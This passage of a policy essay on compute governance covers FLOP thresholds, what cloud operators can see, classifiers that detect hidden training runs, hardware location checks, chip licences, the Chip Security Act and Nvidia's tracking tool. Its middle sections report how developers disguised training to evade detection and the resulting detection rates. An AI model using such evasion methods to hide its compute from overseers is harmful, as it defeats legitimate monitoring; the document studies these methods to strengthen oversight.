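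The defence works only if models below a threshold are less worrying than those above it. On Epoch AI's estimates, the European threshold covers GPT-4 but not the much better DeepSeek-V3.2, and even GPT-5 appears to fall below 10^26 FLOP. Hooker was right that a fixed number goes out of date. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is a sensible remedy, but it requires officials to judge what a model can do, which they cannot learn by counting operations.

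Lowering the threshold would catch efficient models, but it would also catch many others. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that even without a change, 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Heim and Koessler accept that regulators may have reason to lower a threshold as algorithms improve, or to raise it if the models above it prove harmless or too numerous to supervise.

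### Reinforcement learning and heavy inference

Developers now put much more computation into models after the first large training run. In reinforcement learning, one of these later stages, a model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore the later stages. These stages usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model.

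That advice is now out of date. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of the main training run. DeepSeek reported spending more than 10 per cent of the main run's cost on the later training of V3.2. California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold. The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests counting them too, along with the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data.

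A regulator adding up these stages is still measuring the amount of compute, but also has to know which jobs contributed to which model. A developer may do the main run with one cloud company and the reinforcement learning with another, months later. Artificial data is even harder to count, because a developer produces it by running a finished model and saving the text, which is the same work as answering customers. Whether the job counts towards the threshold depends on what the developer does with the text afterwards.

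A threshold on training compute also leaves out the computation used to run the model. At two operations per parameter for each token, Llama 3.1-405B would have to generate about 47 trillion tokens to use as much computation as its training took. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that developers could use extra inference to make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. Hacking tests by Lyptus Research support this, since the same model handled much longer tasks when allowed five times as many tokens. But a weak model eventually stops improving with extra inference. According to the essay, a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute.

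Regulators could also count inference, but the essay points out that the threshold would then depend on how someone uses the model. A cloud company can easily add up a customer's chip-hours, but it would have more trouble telling whether the customer used them to answer a million short questions or to make one long attempt to break into a bank.

### What a data-centre operator can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper by Heim and others, uses published policies and interviews with six commercial providers to examine what cloud companies know about their customers' computing jobs. The table summarises its findings.

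| Type of information | Examples | Do operators collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment details, login addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, probably with some loss of speed |
| Individual machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Yes, probably with some loss of speed |
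| The job itself | Code, data, settings | No | Not applicable |

An operator can use billing records alone to set an upper limit on how much computation a customer has done. If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, the chips can perform at most 5.1 × 10^24 operations, even at full theoretical speed with 8-bit numbers. The operator can therefore rule out that the customer trained a model above 10^25 FLOP on them, without knowing what the job was.

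This calculation covers only one cloud provider. A customer could do half a training run with one provider and finish it with another. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers also watch how fast a customer computes, because a cluster fast enough for a very large run deserves attention before the total reaches the threshold. Providers would have to share records and know who is really paying to catch a customer who divides a run among them, so enforcing a rule about size still requires checks on identity.

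Besides exchanging little data with the internet, a large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and produces regular patterns of traffic between them. Programs called classifiers can use such signs to identify the type of job automatically. In one experiment on more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, classifiers distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than a commercial cloud offers, and no one was trying to hide anything.

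### Can a customer disguise training?

Three studies tested classifiers against deliberate attempts to hide what a computer was doing. Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine kinds of chip and developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each. Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and recorded its current for five seconds at a time. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre.

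| Study | Undisguised jobs | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of training detected | 27% detected in five minutes, at least 87% over a day |

Training is recognisable because the chips repeat a cycle in which they compute, exchange results and adjust the model. In a large run, each cycle takes about a second, and the power draw rises and falls with it. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes inference as varying randomly with demand. On the single H200, the clearest feature was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model.

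The disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect mixed small updates to a few added parameters with long stretches of ordinary inference. They used an extra rule to check for the dip that even these updates leave. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In the data-centre simulation, the best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step. This did not reduce speed, but in small trials the operator needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to train an equally good model. A developer with that much computation to spare may still succeed, but disguising a large secret run would make it considerably larger.

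A highly accurate classifier can still produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9 per cent of training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. Suppose a cloud company with 10,000 large jobs has 100 secret training runs among them. At those rates, the classifier would catch 99 of them and flag about 300 innocent jobs, so three out of four alarms would be false. The company could investigate by asking customers for an explanation, but it would have to question the customers behind the 300 innocent jobs too.

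The results also depend on who controls the measurements. A customer renting chips usually cannot alter the cloud company's readings, but an operator hiding its own training from a government can, because its software reads the chip's sensors and could replay old readings. Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore needs hardware that stops operators from disabling or falsifying the readings, which comes close to Doctorow's description of a machine that obeys someone other than its owner. A meter on the power cable avoids this because the owner still controls everything the computer does, but it requires inspectors on site.

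The evidence for a building-wide meter is still weak. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and in their standard simulation one job accounted for nine-tenths of the AI power. They also warn that the meter detects a regular rhythm, so other jobs with a similar cycle would trigger it. These power swings can cause problems for the electricity grid, so data centres have an innocent reason to smooth them out, and the equipment for doing so might also weaken the signal.

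More detailed measurement creates a privacy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical traces to recover parts of models, and that others have reconstructed users' text from traces of how a model routes its work internally. A precise enough sensor may therefore reveal content to someone who never opens a file. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the number of readings by a factor of 256, so regulators could probably use a slower sensor. Nobody has shown how slow it must be to keep the content private.

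### Proving facts about a training run

An inspector could ask the developer for proof of how it used its chips instead of guessing from outside. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme with three parts. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model held in the chip's memory. The developer keeps enough records to show which training run produced the snapshot. Governments track chip sales so that nobody can assemble a large cluster outside the scheme.

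Inspectors could detect a large run by checking a small random sample of chips. If a tenth of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run and each kept a snapshot of it, inspectors who checked 50 of the company's chips at random would have about a 0.5 per cent chance (0.9^50) of missing the run. If only one chip in 10,000 took part, they would miss it more than 99 times in 100. The method therefore suits a rule that exempts small-scale computing.

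To check the developer's records, inspectors can repeat parts of the training and compare the results. The results may not match exactly, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and the differences build up. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) presents a way to control these differences. In one test, training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5 seconds. But the auditor has to repeat the work, so the developer must trust a third party with its data. Ansari describes Shavit's suggestion of using a computing cluster that both sides trust.

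Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data, would remove the need for that trust. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can prove that a particular model produced an answer, that a developer carried out each training step correctly on a fixed set of data, or that the training had some required property, such as a privacy protection. The proof still reveals the training method to the inspector, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that this method is often a trade secret.

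These proofs work only for small models so far. One system, zkDL, handles a network with 10 million parameters, while Llama 3.1-405B has about 40,000 times as many. The 2025 framework paper reports that zkDL takes less than a second to prove each training step, but *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports tens of seconds for the training calculation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the computing resources needed for language models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it did not prove a full training run. It added up results from tests of separate operations on artificial data, with one text of 512 tokens at a time. Ansari classes proof of training among the methods that still need basic development.

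Even with faster proofs, a developer could prove that it carried out a declared run as described without showing that it carried out no others. To rule out a secret run, inspectors have to account for all the chip-hours the developer had, which is why Shavit's scheme includes tracking chip sales. They would need ordinary records of who owns and rents the chips as well as the cryptography.

### Which distinctions need sight of the content

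An operator can use its own billing records to tell a large customer from a small one, and the customer can do little to falsify them. This is the most reliable distinction available, provided that the customer has not divided the work among several companies.

Training and inference are harder to separate, and developers are unintentionally making this more difficult. For much of a reinforcement learning run, the model generates attempts at tasks, with updates in between. This resembles the mixture Gargiulo and Kulp's evaders used as a disguise. Neither their study nor Rahman and Tajdari's lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training jobs, so the high accuracy figures may not apply to this now-common kind of training.

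Operators cannot currently tell which model a customer is running or what data the model is trained on without looking at the customer's code or data, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*. Applying Biden's executive order required this information, because the order set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In principle, a developer could prove cryptographically that its data came from an approved collection, but someone would first have to decide which collections are safe.

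Purpose is even harder to determine. The Berlin firm could do the same job for a drug company and for a client who wants a poison, because a model that predicts which molecules are toxic helps both. An inspector who read every file would still have to find out what the client intended. This difficulty doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, since even a perfect test of what the program does would give the same result for both clients.

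A government that wants to stop harmful work therefore has to question customers or investigate what they do with the results.

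## Chips that report on or restrict their own use

Governments could skip some of that questioning if the chips enforced part of the rules. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or beside a chip that reports the chip's location or use, or restricts how it can be used. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argue that such features could make export controls more targeted. If nobody could link a chip into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, officials could approve its sale to a hospital and worry less about who got hold of it later.

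In April 2026 Ansari reviewed proposals for 20 mechanisms and rated the readiness of each as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". The ratings rest on published research because several of the mechanisms have not been built. The table outlines four designs. A key here is a secret number that its holder uses to sign messages. The matching public number lets anyone check a signature but not produce one.

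| Design | What goes in | What the system checks | If the check fails | Who holds the keys | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | A random number from a trusted server | How soon the chip's signed reply arrives | The server reports it | The chip, with the manufacturer vouching for it | Near-term |
| Expiring licence | A signed allowance of time or operations | The signature and what remains of the allowance | The chip slows down or stops | The issuer of licences | Mostly requires R&D |
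| Limited links | A list of approved chips | Whether the chip at the other end is on the list | The link runs at low speed | Whoever signs the list | Speculative |
| Approval by several parties | A request to start a large run | Whether enough parties have signed | The run does not start | Each party has its own | Speculative |

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a key stored inside and sends it back. The signature tells the server which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

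maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2, or 1,000 km, from the server.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is the Texan company's H100 in Malaysia. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 2,000 km away, because a signal through fibre would need at least 20 milliseconds to go there and back. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious official would assume the chip could be up to 1,500 km away, which still rules out Hainan.

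Real cables bend and network equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. A congested network can make an honest owner's chip look too far away, but it cannot make a distant chip look near. An owner cannot do so either, because they can delay a reply but cannot send it before the random number arrives. This assumes the key never leaves the chip, since anyone who copied it could answer from somewhere else.

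The method is cheap but only modestly accurate. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, whose estimates Ansari cites, expect a network of several dozen servers to cost less than $1 million over several years. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. Officials could distinguish Malaysia from China, but they might not notice if someone moved a chip from Singapore across the strait to Johor.

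A location check also says nothing about who is using the chip. INF Tech's rented chips in Jakarta would have passed every test.

### Licences that run out

An expiring licence is a message, signed by its issuer, that allows one chip to run for a set time or number of operations. The chip checks the signature against the issuer's public key, which the manufacturer has fixed in the silicon, and counts down the allowance as it runs. Each licence includes a fresh random number from the chip, so the owner can't reuse an old one.

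An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A quarterly licence for that amount would cover normal use, and the issuer would not need to know what the chip computed. In a version by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2024), a chip with an expired licence drops to 1 per cent of its performance, so a thousand H100s would perform like ten. They compare the scheme to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features already built into their Intel processors.

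James Petrie, another researcher on these mechanisms, proposes spreading the restriction over thousands of small switches on the chip, each checking the licence separately. Ten thousand switches of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small switches leave enough room for protection against tampering.

An expiring licence makes a purchased chip more like a rented one, because the issuer can disable it by not renewing the licence. Innocent owners also depend on the issuer's reliability, since their chips would stop working if the licensing office lost its records or a war cut communications. Ansari rates remote disablement as technically requiring R&D but politically speculative, because many states would refuse to depend on a foreign office.

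### Limits on links outside an approved group

Large training runs need fast links between chips. Aarne and colleagues discuss an idea from a BIS request for comments that would limit a chip to exchanging less than 1 gigabyte of data a second with anything outside its approved group, or pod. Inside the pod, the chips could communicate at full speed, up to 900 gigabytes a second for an H100.

Suppose two pods train copies of a model with 10 billion parameters and regularly exchange an update of 20 gigabytes. Each exchange takes about 0.02 seconds at 900 gigabytes a second, but 20 seconds at 1 gigabyte a second. If the chips compute for seven seconds between exchanges, they would spend about three-quarters of their time waiting at the slower speed.

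Developers can avoid much of the waiting by exchanging updates less often. The developers of INTELLECT-1, a model trained on computers in several countries, synchronised them once every 38 minutes, so a 20-second exchange would take less than 1 per cent of the time. So far, developers have used these methods for models of up to about 10 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with the frontier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), favours hardware limits on AI but, as Ansari notes, questions how long limits on links will remain useful. Nobody has published an analysis of what speed limit would stop frontier training without hindering other large computing jobs.

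This design comes closest to separating control of compute from control of its use. The chip needs no information about the customer or the job, and if the factory fixed the groups permanently, nobody would hold a key afterwards. But when a chip breaks, the owner can't replace it unless someone signs a new list for the pod, and that person then decides whose clusters can be repaired.

### Approval of large runs by several parties

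Under multiparty approval, chips would start a large run only after several parties had signed the request. The number of signatures required determines how much power each party has over the others. If five governments share the keys and all must sign, any one of them can block a run. If three signatures are enough, blocking a run takes three refusals, but three governments can approve a run that the other two consider dangerous.

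No prototype exists. Ansari lists unresolved questions, such as who chooses the signatories and what happens when one doesn't respond. If signatories applied only a size limit, a simple cap would have the same effect. If they judge requests individually, they will want to know what the developer is training and why, so they will be controlling use as well as compute.

### Securing a chip against its owner

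Mechanisms that report on or restrict a chip's use have to work even if the chip's owner wants to defeat them, whereas most security features protect a computer's owner from outsiders. The H100 already has keys built in at the factory and checks that its firmware is genuine, but its designers meant these features for cloud customers who share machines. Kulp and colleagues warn that the features do not protect the chip from physical attack.

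Ansari's assessment depends on who owns the chips. Existing protections are probably enough against companies that want to avoid fees or reporting. A state with a specialised laboratory can take a chip apart, but doing this to thousands of chips would not be worth the cost. Tampering with the design or at the factory is a more serious threat, because it could affect every chip produced. Ansari concludes that the aim should be to ensure that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections, and that chips need not be tamper-proof.

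The papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe a more ambitious design. A second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, checks everything that goes in or out, and erases its keys if someone breaks the seal. It could enforce a licence, count operations or report a location. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and support simpler rules.

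Aarne and colleagues estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these chips, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. If companies had started in December 2026, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that by then more countries may be able to make advanced chips without these features.

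### What Congress and Nvidia have adopted

Congress is close to requiring exporters to track chips, but not to requiring them to restrict what the chips do. The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The defence bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

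Accounts differ on what the Chip Security Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes location verification as mandatory, relaying a statement from a House committee that backs the act. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the act does not force companies to adopt location tracking or remote shut-off.

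*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which supports the Korean account. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. This can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department may demand only techniques that were feasible when the act became law, which seems to rule out the more speculative designs. Rehman objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled audit, and wants inspectors to arrive unannounced.

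Nvidia announced its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 as optional software that customers would install themselves. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require the tool for "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, based outside the United States. The tool lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 processors, a small share of the world's stock. Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

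According to Nvidia's technical description, the software collects signed measurements from each chip and sends them to an Nvidia service, which checks that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. This is remote attestation, in which a device provides a cryptographically signed statement of its identity and software. The service offers it only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not for the H100 or H200.

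Attestation identifies a chip but does not locate it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) states that the tool uses communication delays to assess location, but Nvidia's technical description does not mention this measurement. It is therefore unclear how much the reported location depends on what operators enter when they enrol their machines.

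In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable, at least for simple forms of tracking.

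Aarne and colleagues hoped that governments would accept narrower export controls if chips enforced part of the rules, but none of this has yet led to that. The same defence package contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, even though those chips are among the few that can send Nvidia signed reports. If the package passes, tracking will supplement the ban.

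### Whoever can update the rule can change it

A chip with an expiring licence can check whether the licence has a valid signature, but not why the issuer granted or refused it. An office set up to keep chips from weapons laboratories could later refuse licences to companies from a country in a trade dispute, without changing the hardware. Limits in firmware can also be changed, because manufacturers need to issue updates to fix faults, and whoever can sign an update can install a different limit. Critics can therefore argue that a mechanism introduced for a narrow purpose gives whoever controls it a general power they could use later.

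Proposals already exist for much broader uses. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use caps on operations, offline licences and fixed groups of chips to build a worldwide "pause button" for training powerful AI. An export office could use much the same hardware to stop smuggling, so what the hardware is used for depends on who holds the keys and what they decide.

In 1993, the US government introduced the Clipper chip to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had a key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of it. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to a call. The chip could not check whether they had that authority, so callers had to trust the agencies to follow the procedure. Few private customers bought Clipper phones, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

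The computer scientist Matt Blaze found in 1994 that users could make the Clipper chip encrypt their calls without giving the government a usable key. In August 2025 Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cited Clipper as a warning that backdoors help attackers. A central store of keys is an attractive target, but Blaze's discovery better illustrates a different risk, that owners may find ways around a restriction.

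In the early 2000s, a group of companies that included Microsoft and Intel planned "trusted computing", in which a security chip would let an ordinary PC prove to others what software it was running. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson warned in a widely read FAQ that this would move control from the PC's owner to software companies. He argued that these companies could lock customers in and that governments could use the same technology to censor documents remotely.

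Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, took a more qualified view in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003). He thought most of the planned features would protect owners and objected mainly to remote attestation, because it treated the owner as an adversary. He proposed an "owner override" that would let owners choose what their computer reported about its software. Owners could still detect an intruder's changes, but a website could not force them to use approved programs.

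Security chips are now standard in PCs, where they mostly protect passwords and encrypted disks. Some online games won't run without them, but the remote censorship that Anderson feared has not become normal. This is some evidence that a general power can stay largely unused. Schoen's owner override would not work for export controls, because the owner is the person officials suspect, and a smuggler could use the override to report a false location.

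Buyers may also react to a mechanism that does not exist. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's statement, which referred to US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's remote shut-off technology as mature. The next day, Nvidia denied that its products had backdoors for remote access or control (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). The regulator did not cite any fault found in the chip. China's government also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, so its concern may have been partly a pretext, but the American proposals gave it that pretext.

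Nvidia replied at greater length in the August post that cited Clipper. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the post to David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. Reber ruled out any kill switch. He argued that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and likened it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since a kill switch would make its chips harder to sell abroad. Reber's argument about hackers is still sound, because a command that can stop thousands of chips is dangerous whoever controls it.

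### Limiting what the key holder can do

One reply to these objections is to make the rule permanent. If the factory builds in a limit on links between chips and nobody can update it, a later government cannot change it. But nobody can fix a security flaw in it either, and a fixed limit goes out of date as developers learn to train better models with the same compute.

Open designs address the risk of hidden functions. Petrie and colleagues recommend publishing the design of the processor that enforces the rules. Nvidia has open-sourced the part of Fleet Intelligence that customers install, so buyers can read the code to see what it collects. But checking that a finished chip matches its published design is much harder, and openness does not restrict what a key holder may sign.

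Sharing the keys does restrict it. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or a majority of a chosen set of governments. The choice of key holders matters, though. Clipper had two, but both were agencies of the US government, the party its critics distrusted. A Chinese buyer would probably find keys shared between the US and Dutch governments no more reassuring. If the Chinese government also held a share, the buyer might feel safer, but the United States could no longer use the mechanism against China without China's consent.

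A simpler design reports a chip's location but cannot switch the chip off. A false report or a hacked server could then start an investigation, but it could not shut down a hospital's computers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software works this way. It only reads data, and TechSpot notes that Nvidia has no technical means of disabling a chip found in the wrong country.

Enforcement is weaker without a shut-off, because a smuggler can disconnect a chip from the reporting service and keep using it. Officials then have to work out whether the chip has been stolen, sold or broken. Brass and Aarne describe a stronger version called region locking, in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. That would make smuggled chips less useful, but it brings back the shut-off.

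Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool shows how a reporting system can expand without any change to the chips. In August 2025 Reber defended software features on the grounds that they were optional and under the user's control. By the end of 2026 Nvidia was making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for a class of foreign customers.

Besides location, the tool records power use, temperature, memory activity and traffic between chips. Rahman and Tajdari used readings of this kind to tell training from other work. Nvidia says customers manage the data, and neither Nvidia nor BIS has announced plans to classify workloads this way. But an operator that runs the software to prove where its chips are will also collect much of the data an auditor would need to work out what the chips are doing.

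## What suppliers and governments can do with their control of compute

Nvidia's tracking tool gives the company a view of its customers' machines that it did not have when it only sold them chips. Governments can use such a position regardless of why the company wanted it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines networks in which money, goods or information pass through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can see what passes through it, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison where one guard could watch every cell. The government can also shut others out of the hub, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect.

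One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the bank that became Citibank. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Each new member made the service more useful to the others, so leaving became harder. Its founders wanted cheaper transactions, but the United States and its allies later used SWIFT to trace money and exclude banks. In 2012, for example, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that the European Union had sanctioned.

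According to Farrell and Newman, a government can use a hub this way only if it has legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. In their other case, the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over information but had no institution that could demand the exclusion of other countries. It could therefore use the internet for surveillance but not to deny access. European governments are less able to conduct such surveillance because EU privacy laws limit the data that internet companies may collect or store.

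The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse a chip shipment, and it collects the names of buyers, their parent companies and, in some cases, their customers to decide whether to do so. Even a rule that covered only hardware would give officials some of this information, because they can't enforce a limit on chips without knowing where the chips go.

Cloud companies fit the theory of weaponized interdependence better than chip makers do. A tenant needs the cloud company for every hour of computing, much as a bank needs SWIFT for every message. A delivered chip usually keeps working even if Nvidia objects to its owner, so the chip maker's hold depends on the owner's need for repairs, software and the next generation of chips. Farrell and Newman write mainly about states, but *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) applies the term to any "actor" that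 exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, which can include a company.

### Three layers of control

Governments often say they want "compute sovereignty", meaning control over the computing power their country relies on. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides this into three levels: the territory where the data centre is located, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of the company that supplies its chips.

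The Texan company's H100 in Malaysia shows how the levels differ. Malaysia can send inspectors into the building or order the electricity company to disconnect it. The United States can give orders to the American owner and can stop Nvidia from selling it more chips. If a Malaysian company bought the data centre, the United States would lose its direct authority over the owner but keep its influence over the supply of chips.

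According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, Hawkins and colleagues surveyed nine large cloud companies and found AI chips in 132 of the companies' 225 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres). These regions were in 33 countries, including only one in South America (Brazil) and one in Africa (South Africa). If sovereignty also requires a domestic cloud company, only the United States, China and a few European countries have it. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, so by the third standard even most of these European countries depend on the United States.

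The survey counts regions, however, and a region may have a few dozen AI chips or many thousands, so the counts can hide large differences between countries. In an earlier survey, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, the same researchers, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, found that China had 27 regions with Nvidia chips in October 2023 and the United States had 22, but eight of the nine regions that offered H100s were American.

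A country's domestic data centres are still subject to foreign influence if a foreign company runs them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024, with the amount invested as a rough measure of computing power.

| Home of the operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
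|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country, if not China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another country | 12% | About 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Among projects with an identified operator, American companies run about three-quarters by investment, both overall and in AI. The Chinese figures are almost certainly too low, because China publishes little about its data centres. Many of the projects were still at the planning stage in 2024.

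An American operator gives the US government what Richardson and colleagues call a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis for claiming authority over something abroad. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. In June 2025 Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath that it could not guarantee to keep data stored in France from US authorities, as ciphertalk recounts in *Sovereign Compute*. A legal claim does not always give the US government control, since the host country may object and the company may resist. But the claim covers a lot of the world's computing. The World Bank reports an estimate that the United States supplies 87 per cent of cloud computing exports.

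### Three disputes over Microsoft's services

In 2025 three customers of Microsoft lost access to some of its services, or said they had. Only the first case involved AI services.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September the company announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services (Khaleej Times, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians*, 2025). In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a letter to employees, Microsoft's president Brad Smith wrote that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

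Smith wrote that Microsoft had examined its own accounts, documents and messages, and had not looked at the customer's content. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. So a cloud company can act on the purpose of a job without reading the customer's files, but in this case it needed someone else to reveal the purpose. AI services in the cloud generally run on AI chips, though Smith did not say how much computing the unit had used or what the AI services did.

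Microsoft's decision may have come too late to have much effect. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reproduces a Guardian report that the unit seemed to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's request for comment. If the sources were right, cutting the unit off from Microsoft's cloud could not stop the surveillance while a competitor was willing to take the unit as a customer.

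The second dispute began when the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on 18 July 2025 (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*, 2025). The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of Nayara, which has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity. By 28 July Microsoft had suspended Nayara's email, Teams messaging and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, saying that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data without notice and that neither American nor Indian law required this.

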